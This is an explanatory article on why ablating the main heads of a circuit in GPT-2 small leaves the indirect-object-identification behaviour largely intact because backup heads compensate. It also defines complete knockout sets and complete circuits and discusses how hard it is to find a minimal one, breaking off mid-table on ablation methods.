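# Incomplete knockouts: why ablating a circuit's main components can leave a behaviour in place, and how to tell when a knockout set is complete

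## Circuits, ablation and the name-completion task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Its basic experiment, which resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, is to find the parts of a language model that seem to produce some behaviour, switch them off, and check whether the behaviour is gone when the model runs again.

Ablating, or switching off, the components that produce a behaviour often fails to remove it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When they switched off an attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution and made up part of the loss. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released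 in 2019. On a simple name-completion task, other components take over when a researcher switches off the three that normally supply the name. Removing a behaviour can therefore require switching off more components than the ones that produce it in the intact model.

### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for such models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding and passes these vectors through 12 layers, each of which has two stages.

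The first stage of each layer consists of attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. A head moves information between tokens. At each position it computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, reads mostly from the tokens with high weights, and writes a transformed copy of what it read to the current position. The second stage is a feedforward block, usually called an MLP, made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector at its own position, passes it through a nonlinear function, and writes a fixed vector scaled by the result.

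*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each position as carrying one vector, the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read one another's output, but a component in a later layer reads the whole sum. If ablation removes one component's output from that sum, the later component receives a different input and may produce a different output.

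After the last layer the model normalises the stream at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are nearly a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. With the final normalisation written in, and leaving out its centring step and learned weights:

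$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_0 + \sum_c o_c\Big) W_U$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding of the last token, $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at that position, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $\sigma$ is the scale the normalisation divides by. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, each component adds its own share to every logit, which a researcher can calculate directly. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, so removing one component usually changes $\sigma$ and therefore the shares of all the others.

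For a task with one right answer and one obvious wrong one, the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so each increase of 1 in the logit difference multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 2.7.

### Circuits and ablation

From here on, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can switch off separately, whether an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) summarises two requirements that researchers commonly set for a circuit.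 Removing it should degrade performance (necessity), and the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour (sufficiency).

Both demands rely on ablation, or knockout, which replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the task while the rest of the model runs normally. Zero ablation sets the output to a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. The choice of method can change whether a component appears to matter for the task.

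A knockout set is the group of components that a researcher ablates together to remove a behaviour. It may include primary components, which produce the behaviour in the intact model, and backup components, which contribute little in the intact model but more once the primary ones are ablated. Self-repair is any change in the rest of the model that offsets the loss of an ablated component, whether or not a backup component causes it.

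### Direct and total effect

Researchers can measure a component's importance by its total effect or its direct effect, and self-repair makes the two differ. The total effect is the change in the output when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything downstream recompute. The direct effect is the change when the researcher ablates it but holds every other component at its value from the intact run, so that the output loses only the component's own contribution to the final sum. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, while calculating the component's share of the logits, with $\sigma$ held fixed, approximates the direct effect.

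McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which a component has a direct effect but no total effect. The output is $y = x + f$. Component $x$ normally writes a value $u$. Component $f$ comes later, and it writes 0 when $x$ has its normal value and $u$ otherwise. In the intact model, $y = u + 0 = u$. If $x$ is set to zero while $f$ is frozen at 0, the output drops to 0, so the direct effect of $x$ is $u$. If $f$ is free to change, the output is $0 + u = u$, so the total effect of $x$ is zero.

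Someone who ablated components one at a time would conclude that neither $x$ nor $f$ matters, although removing both destroys the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that importance scores taken from the intact model can underestimate both the primary component, because something compensates for its loss, and the backup, because it has not yet acted. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same value as an irrelevant component on every such score.

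The gap also appears in real models, though it is less extreme. In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt components that depend on it.

Wang and colleagues estimate the direct effects of single heads in GPT-2 small with a technique they call path patching. They run the model on a sentence, but give one head the output it would have had on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They freeze all the other heads at their original outputs and measure how much the logit difference changes. They let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute, so this "direct" effect includes influence that passes through MLPs, which the stricter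 definition above excludes.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of backup components comes from a task called indirect object identification. The model reads

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

and should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, each of them a single token long. Over 100,000 of these prompts GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It does not make "Mary" certain: the right name received 49% of the probability on average, and continuations other than the two names, which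 the logit difference ignores, account for nearly all of the rest.

Three steps suffice to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues traced an implementation of these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They label a head by layer and then by number within the layer, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is the head numbered 6 in layer 9. The total of 26 includes eight backup name movers, which take on the name-copying role when the regular name movers are out of action. The others are these:

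| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | the second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
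| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | names, chiefly "Mary" |

The work starts at the second "John". The duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and write down where it was. The induction heads arrive at much the same signal by a detour. Previous token heads have already marked the word "went" as following a "John", and an induction head at the second "John" finds that mark. (Elsewhere induction heads serve to continue repeated sequences: having seen A followed by B, they raise the score of B when A comes round again. Here the model uses their output as a pointer.)

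The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pick up this signal at the final "to" and pass it to the name movers, which then attend less to "John". The signal carries both the position of the repeated name and its identity. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position information alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing the identity alone lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, a lead for "John" almost as large as the original lead for "Mary".

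The name movers then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the output. This copying is one of the better-supported claims in the paper. When the researchers applied a name mover's weights to the internal representation of a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this is a form of hedging, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training, but they did not test the idea.

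One limitation of the circuit is that it contains only attention heads. GPT-2 small could still do the task well after any single MLP other than the first was knocked out, but it could not do the task at all after all the MLPs beyond the first were knocked out together. The MLPs evidently do something that the 26 heads do not account for.

### Why researchers want complete knockouts

One reason to ablate a component is to show that it is necessary. A fall in performance is good evidence that the model was using the component, but the component may matter even if performance holds steady. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two components perform the same function, removing either one changes little and suggests that it is unimportant, while removing both changes a lot. A null result is therefore good evidence that a component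 is unimportant only if the researcher has also removed any others that could have taken over its function.

Complete knockouts also help check explanations. Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 small uses a particular set of heads to pick the name. If the model still picks the name without them, the claim may be true of the intact model but omit components that can take over when those heads are removed. Gong and colleagues describe this as a circuit that becomes incomplete under the intervention used to test it.

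The most practical reason to ablate a circuit is to remove a capability or an unwanted behaviour. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 small from generating toxic text. They ablated connections between components instead of whole components, and trained a mask to choose as few connections as possible. They wanted the edited model to become bad at the target behaviour (efficacy) but stay good at everything else (specificity).

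Their account also explains why a circuit is a poor guide to what must be removed. One working path from input to output is enough to show that a circuit is sufficient, but removing the behaviour requires cutting every path, including any that carry nothing until the others fail. Their method cut 12 of 11,611 connections. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic completions, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little harm to ordinary text. This was a large reduction for so few connections, but it did not eliminate the behaviour.

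Methods that edit a model's weights have not solved the problem either. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested a range of existing unlearning and localisation methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and none removed a capability both selectively and durably.

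## A knockout that fails in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any heads that write the right name into the output. They switched off the three they had already found, and GPT-2 small still favoured the right name almost as strongly as before. In 2026 Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout and measured what each group of heads contributed before and after it, which makes it possible to trace where the replacement came from.

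### Finding the three name movers

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly rather than through another head. They tested one head at a time by path patching. They replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, kept the other heads frozen, and averaged the change in the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

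Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three are called name movers and the other two negative name movers. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

### The knockout

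Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers by replacing each head's output with its mean over prompts with three different names. Replacing outputs with zeros had given them noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They took a separate mean for each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Such a mean preserves whatever the prompts have in common, including that the head is writing a name, but not which name. It also drops the information that one name occurs twice, which a mean over ordinary prompts would keep.

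Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38. "Mary" would still be about 29 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times before.

This does not contradict the path patching, which held the other heads fixed. In an ordinary ablation they are free to change.

### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that the direct effects of the remaining heads had changed. Several heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer now contributed the most. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it. Some of the S-inhibition heads, which usually steer the name movers away from "John", also contributed directly.

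From the heads with a positive effect, the researchers excluded those that already had a role in the circuit. They kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and named them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. But the selection matters to someone trying to remove the behaviour, because it omits weaker contributors and any head that already had another label.

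In the intact model, the eight do not all behave alike:

| Heads | Attend mainly to | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary" | "Mary", much as the name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John", about equally | both names |
| 11.2 | the first "John" | mostly "John" |
| 9.7 | the second "John" | unclear |

The entry for 9.7 is unclear because Wang and colleagues describe the head in two ways. They say in the main text that it copies the subject from its second mention, but in the appendix that it writes "negatively", which would mean it lowers a name's score.

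The four heads that resemble name movers can compensate for the knockout just by doing more of what they already do. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6, for example, gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.29 in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the knockout, it adds 0.21.

The other four are harder to explain. A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the logit difference, and one that mostly copies "John" should reduce it, yet all four favoured "Mary" once the name movers were knocked out. Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads change. They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training, but did not test this.

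### Measuring the hand-off

Gong and colleagues built all their prompts from the template of the Mary and John sentence, varying the names, places and objects but always putting the correct name first. They drew four samples of 96 prompts and set the three name movers' outputs to zero. The average logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29.

They also calculated each head's direct contribution to the logit difference in both states, using the normalisation scale from the same run. Summed by group, the contributions were:

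| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The three groups do not add up exactly to the logit difference, because the MLPs and the embedding contribute a little too.)

Ablating the three name movers removed 2.52 from the sum, nearly as much as the entire logit difference, and other heads replaced about nine tenths of it. The eight backup heads tripled their contribution, a gain of 1.11, but this was only about half of the replacement. The 133 other heads gained slightly more, 1.17, as their combined contribution to the right answer went from negative to positive.

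The negative name movers probably account for much of the other half, because how strongly they act depends partly on the name movers' output. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ablated both groups on similar prompts. Ablating the two negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers were intact, but by only 0.44 when the name movers had been ablated. Removing the name movers had evidently already eliminated most of the negative heads' effect on the logit difference.

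A rise in direct contribution shows that the backups changed, but not that the model depended on the change. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the behaviour. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, which suggests that other components made up some of the difference when the backups were frozen.

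The backup heads' response is gradual. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers one by one and measured the harm from also ablating a backup at each stage. The average harm from ablating one backup was 0.046 with all the name movers in place, and 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 with one, two and three of them ablated. For randomly chosen heads, it stayed between 0.01 and 0.02. Scaling down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter produced the same steady rise, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on. This fits the view of Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the compensating heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model and that ablation only releases an existing effect.

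### Why the losses were 5% and 11%

Part of the gap between the two percentages comes from their different baselines, which were 3.56 logits for Wang and colleagues and 2.57 for Gong and colleagues. The losses were about 0.18 and 0.28 logits respectively, and a loss of 0.28 from the higher baseline would have been 8%.

That leaves a difference of about 0.1 logits between two experiments that used different prompts and ablation methods. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, each with the names in both orders, and replaced the heads' outputs with means from three-name prompts. Gong and colleagues used one template in one order and replaced the outputs with zeros.

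Erramilli's measurements indicate how much each of these choices can matter. He ablated the same three name movers on four sentence frames, with the names in both orders, and used both mean and zero ablation on the same prompts. Mean ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.30 on average. His figures imply that zero ablation raised it by about 0.12, so the model did very slightly better without its name movers. The choice of replacement value moved the result by about 0.4 logits, several times the gap to be explained. The prompts also mattered, as mean ablation on a single template lowered the logit difference by 0.46 instead of 0.30.

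Either difference could therefore explain the gap, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. If zero ablation is generally milder than mean ablation, as it was on Erramilli's prompts, then Gong and colleagues' larger loss must come from their template. But the comparison is not exact, because Erramilli took his means from ordinary prompts, in which one name does repeat. Gong and colleagues' own result also varied, with a separate experiment using the same template and zero ablation giving a loss of 0.23 instead of 0.28.

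None of this affects the main finding, since the model kept about nine tenths or more of its logit difference in both papers. But neither 5% nor 11% is a fixed property of GPT-2 small, and a loss of a few tenths of a logit is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the replacement value.

### What separate ablations miss

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from ablating the name movers and the backups together. Gong and colleagues compared the loss from each joint ablation with the sum of the losses from ablating the same heads one at a time:

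| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven together caused a loss 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum.

Erramilli found the same pattern with mean ablation. On a single template, ablating the name movers caused a loss of 0.46 logits and ablating the backups caused a loss of 0.35, but ablating both caused a loss of 1.87, more than twice the sum of 0.81. Across his eight combinations of sentence frame and name order, the average loss from ablating both groups was over one logit larger than the two separate losses added together. This held for both mean and zero ablation, although the loss from ablating the name movers alone depends heavily on the method.

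Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model therefore makes both the name movers and their backups look less important than they are. The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, but the drops from ablating each one separately add up to only 0.30. Ablating a single backup lowers the logit difference by less than 0.05 on average. When Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much ablating each one changed the model's output, none of the eight backups was in the top 20.

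Ablating a whole group of heads at once does not correct the error if it is the wrong group. Ablating the three name movers together lowers performance by about as much as the sum of their separate effects, and the same is true of the eight backups. A researcher who tested only one of these groups might reasonably conclude that its heads contribute little. But after the name movers are ablated, ablating the backups lowers performance by a further 1.02, more than three times the drop it causes in the intact model.

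Even zeroing all eleven heads did not remove the behaviour. GPT-2 small still had a logit difference of about 1.27, roughly half its original value, and was 71% accurate on the task.

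## What makes a knockout set complete

The eleven heads that Gong and colleagues zeroed were clearly not a complete knockout set, because GPT-2 small kept a logit difference of 1.27 and still got most prompts right. When the result is less clear, we need a definition of completeness that specifies what score the model would have if the behaviour were gone, and how close to that score is close enough.

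Let $M$ be the pool of components that a researcher is willing to ablate. Let $F(X)$ be the model's average score on the task when the researcher ablates everything in the pool except the components in $X$. Then $F(M)$ is the intact score and $F(\varnothing)$, with the whole pool ablated, is the floor. A set $S$ is a complete knockout set if

$$|F(M \setminus S) - F(\varnothing)| \le \varepsilon\,\big(F(M) - F(\varnothing)\big)$$

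where $M \setminus S$ is the pool without $S$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ablating $S$ must cover at least 90% of the distance from the intact score to the floor. The condition takes the absolute gap because a score far below the floor does not mean that the behaviour is gone. A model with a logit difference of −3 can still tell the two names apart, and prefers the wrong one.

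Whether a set meets this condition depends on the choice of behaviour and prompts, candidate pool, ablation method and tolerance.

The prompts matter because $F$ is an average over them. A set that brings the score to the floor on one sentence template may leave it well above the floor on another. Even when the average is at the floor, the model can still succeed on some prompts if it picks the wrong name on others.

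The choice of pool matters because it sets the floor. If the pool contains all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, ablating all of it should bring the average logit difference close to zero. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so without them nothing about the names reaches the final "to". Ablating the eleven heads produces about half of that drop. But if the pool contained only those eleven heads, the floor would be 1.27, and the set would be complete by definition even though the behaviour survives. A pool is therefore useful only if the model fails the task when the whole pool is ablated.

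Whether a knockout set is complete can depend on the ablation method. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a toy example in which component A does the whole task by itself. Two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel when the model sums the components' outputs. Setting the +1 component to zero ruins the model's output, so under zero ablation that component alone is a complete knockout set, although it carries no information about the task. Mean ablation leaves its output at +1, so the model works as before.

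The tolerance is a matter of judgement. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, used a threshold of the same form to find the heads that the language model Gemma-9B needs for grammar and arithmetic. They set it at the score of a reduced model plus a quarter of the distance to the intact score. They tested how much a few heads could restore, whereas a knockout tests how much of the behaviour is left, but in both cases the threshold scales with the range that the pool controls.

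### Complete circuits

Researchers apply the word "complete" more often to circuits than to knockout sets. Wang and colleagues introduced it for circuits because faithfulness was too easy to satisfy. Their 26-head circuit, run with every other head ablated, came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1, so a faithfulness test alone would not reveal that the backups were missing.

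In their toy example, a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which share no components. The circuits run in parallel and the model combines their results with an OR, so either is enough to produce the behaviour. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only $C_1$ leaves out half of what the model does.

The remedy is to compare the circuit with the model while damaging both. A circuit $C$ is complete if, for every subset $K$ of $C$, the gap

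$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. In the example, take $K = C_1$. The circuit $C_1$ without $K$ is empty and scores nothing, but the model without $K$ still has $C_2$ and does the task. The gap is as large as it can be, so $C_1$ is not complete. The union of $C_1$ and $C_2$ is.

When $K$ is empty, the criterion reduces to the faithfulness test, so a complete circuit is always faithful. When $K = C$, nothing is left of the circuit, so it scores $F(\varnothing)$, which is the floor. The criterion then requires $F(M \setminus C)$ to be close to the floor, which is the definition of a complete knockout set. Every complete circuit is therefore also a complete knockout set, provided that "small" means within the tolerance.

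A complete knockout set is not always a complete circuit. Suppose a behaviour needs both A and B. Ablating A alone removes the behaviour, so {A} is a complete knockout set. But A cannot produce the behaviour without B, so the circuit {A} is not faithful and hence not complete.

A knockout set has to pass the test only for $K = C$, while a complete circuit has to pass it for every $K$. In GPT-2 small, the gaps were small when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed one class of heads at a time, but a search for the worst cases found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads are therefore not a complete circuit. They could still be a complete knockout set, because a large gap at some smaller $K$ doesn't determine the score when all 26 are removed.

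### Hitting every path

It is easiest to work out what a knockout set must contain if each component either works or does not. The behaviour then appears whenever all the components in at least one group, called a path, are working. A group counts as a path if it would produce the behaviour with the other paths gone, even if it contributes nothing in the intact model.

A knockout set removes the behaviour exactly when it contains at least one component from every path that can produce the behaviour, because losing one component breaks a path and any unbroken path is enough to keep the behaviour going. Computer scientists call such a set a hitting set.

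Suppose there are two paths, {A, N} and {A, B}. A might be a component that detects which name is repeated, N a name mover that uses this information, and B the backup for N.

| Components ablated | Path {A, N} | Path {A, B} | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | broken | works | remains |
| N and B | broken | broken | gone |
| A | broken | broken | gone |

Ablating N alone leaves the behaviour in place because a backup takes over, as happened with the name movers. Ablating N and the backup together removes the behaviour, and so does ablating the upstream component that both paths need. A knockout set can therefore be complete without including any backups.

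{A} is the smallest set that works, but it may be a poor choice because components early in a circuit often serve many tasks. The induction heads in GPT-2 small, for instance, also continue repeated sequences. If A serves other tasks, ablating it damages those as well as removing the target behaviour, whereas N and B may do little besides copying names. The path rule identifies the sets that work, but choosing among them requires knowing what else each component does.

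### AND, OR and sums

Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, and some add their contributions together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as made of three kinds of combination, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They built a one-layer toy transformer with two heads to show each kind, and the first three rows below give its output. The last row is a made-up case in which a primary component adds 3 to the score, while its backup adds 0.5 when the primary is working and 2.5 when it is not.

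| Combination | Both working | First ablated | Second ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Primary and backup | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |

If a behaviour needs both of two components (AND), ablating either one does as much damage as ablating both. If either component is enough (OR), the behaviour is unaffected until both are ablated. If their contributions add, ablating each component removes only what it contributed, and the separate losses sum to the joint loss.

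The primary and its backup fall between a sum, where their separate effects add up, and an OR, where either one alone is enough. Ablating the primary lowers performance by 1, and ablating the backup lowers it by 0.5. Ablating both lowers it by 3.5, more than the 1.5 from adding the separate effects. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small show a milder version of this.

From these cases Chen and colleagues derive what the smallest sets must contain. To preserve the behaviour, a circuit needs every input to an AND, every input to a sum, and one input to each OR. To remove it, a researcher must cut one input to each AND, every input to a sum, and every input to each OR. (They call this second property "completeness", although it covers only the removal of the whole circuit, the case $K = C$ above.)

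One of their toy circuits shows how far the two sets can differ. Its output is (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4). If each bracket is worth 1, the intact circuit scores 2. The pool is the four A components.

- {A1, A2, A3} is a faithful circuit, because it scores 2 with A4 ablated. As a knockout set it is incomplete: A4 survives and keeps the score at 1.
- {A1, A3, A4} is a complete knockout set, because A2 on its own produces nothing. As a circuit it is unfaithful and scores only 1.

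Both sets have three members, but neither can substitute for the other. A researcher who ablates a small faithful circuit will typically leave the spare inputs to the ORs intact, because any method that rewards small circuits favours omitting them.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the connections GPT-2 small uses on the name task into ANDs, ORs and sums. The ORs nearly always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, or several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover. The ANDs mostly joined heads with different functions. They classified the three name movers as a sum, which fits Gong and colleagues' ablations.

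The tolerance also starts to matter when contributions are summed. If every contribution is positive and none changes when others are removed, the smallest set can be found easily by ablating the largest contributors first and stopping when the remainder is within the tolerance. The general problem is difficult because contributions depend on one another.

### Components that lower the score

The path rule assumes that restoring a component never makes the behaviour weaker. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) call the corresponding property of circuits monotonicity, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when it gains components. They prove that if this holds, the smallest set that shares a component with every faithful circuit is also the smallest blocking set, which is a set whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Likewise, the smallest set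 that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.

Enlarging a complete knockout set can make it incomplete if some components lower the score, as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small do for the right name. Suppose three components contribute +2, +1 and −1, for an intact score of 2. Ablating the first leaves +1 and −1, which cancel, so the score is at the floor and the set is complete. Ablating the −1 component as well raises the score to 1, so the larger set is incomplete.

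The first set counts as complete only because the remaining components happen to balance each other. Anything that upsets that balance, such as a different template, could bring the behaviour back. When the pool includes components like these, a researcher cannot assume that ablating a few extra heads is safer.

Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter test of faithfulness can restore monotonicity. The circuit must match the model across a range of inputs, and it must still match when the excluded components take any values in a second range. The second range must be at least as wide as the first and include every combination of the values that the components can take separately. Adding a component back then gives it a value the test already covered, so the larger circuit still passes. Proving that a circuit passes is slow, and they did it for small image classifiers, not language models.

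### What counts as minimal

The criteria for including a component differ between a complete circuit and a minimal knockout set. Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if, for each component $v$, there is some set $K$ of other components in the circuit such that removing $v$ after $K$ noticeably changes the score. This criterion keeps backup components in the circuit. In the example with paths {A, N} and {A, B}, removing B from the intact circuit changes nothing, but removing it after N destroys the behaviour, so B belongs in the circuit. The circuit {A, N, B} is both complete and minimal. All 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit passed this test, although some changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

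The knockout set {A, N, B} is larger than necessary, because ablating A alone would have been enough. A knockout set is minimal if no smaller part of it would also work. {A} and {N, B} are both minimal, and {A} is the smallest knockout set.

Checking components one at a time does not always establish even this weaker kind of minimality. In the +2, +1, −1 example, a researcher could ablate all three components and then restore each one separately. Each restoration moves the score off the floor, so each component looks necessary to the set. But restoring +1 and −1 together leaves the score at the floor, so ablating them was unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit "locally minimal" when it passes only the one-at-a-time check, and prove that this problem does not occur when faithfulness is monotonic.

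Published circuits often have some of these properties without the others. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports separate tests of whether six circuits preserve the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in them, and whether they are minimal. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

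### How hard it is to find the smallest set

The whole pool is a complete knockout set, so finding one is trivial. If the behaviour is monotonic, finding a minimal one is also easy. The experimenter starts with the whole pool ablated and restores components one by one, ablating a component again only if restoring it moves the score off the floor. For 144 heads this takes 144 tests, but the result depends on the order. In the two-path example, restoring A first leads to {N, B}, while restoring N and B first leads to {A}.

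Finding the smallest knockout set is computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of feedforward layers. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide, for a given network, input and number $u$, whether there is a set of at most $u$ neurons whose zero ablation changes the output. Anyone can check a proposed set by running the network once without it, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such a set efficiently in every case. The version that covers all possible inputs is at least as hard, and checking a proposed set for it takes more than one run.

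Finding such a set remains intractable, in the sense of parameterised complexity, even when the set is small and the network's depth, numbers of inputs and outputs, weights and biases are all small too. Roughly, the exponent in the running time is expected to grow with the size of the set. Among 144 heads there are 487,344 sets of three, which a researcher could test given enough time, but about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven.

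Approximation does not help much either. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, and efficient schemes that can get within whatever percentage of its size one chooses. They also show that the path rule's own problem, finding a small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour, is NP-hard.

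These are worst-case results about neurons in multilayer perceptrons. They are relevant to transformers, which contain such layers, but they do not show that finding the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 small is hard. A trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

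Hadad and colleagues note that the hitting-set problem is also NP-complete, but that modern solvers often handle it well in practice. However, a solver needs a list of the paths, and dormant paths are the most likely to be missing from it.

A short list of candidates helps more. Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem of deciding, for a given list of neurons, whether ablating any subset up to a chosen size would change the output. They proved that the computation required grows steeply only with the length of the list, not with the size of the network. Eleven candidates have 2,048 subsets, few enough to test them all, but the 26 heads of the name-task circuit have about 67 million.

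## Choosing how to ablate and what to measure

Two researchers can ablate the same heads and disagree about whether the behaviour is gone if they replace the heads' outputs with different values or score the model's answers differently.

### What to put in the component's place

A good replacement removes the information a component carries about the prompt and disturbs nothing else. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of that information "deletion" and any further harm "spoofing". Spoofing can happen because the replacement resembles the component's output for some other prompt, or because it conflicts with the model's other activations in a way that never occurred in training, and so disrupts later components. Only the harm from deletion shows that the model needed the component.

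| Replacement | Information it leaves in | Distance from normal activations | False verdict it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | None, not even what the output has in common across prompts | Often large | The behaviour is gone, when later components have only lost a constant they rely on |
| Mean over reference prompts | Whatever the reference prompts share | Moderate, though no real prompt may produce the mean | The set is incomplete, when the mean still carries part of the answer |
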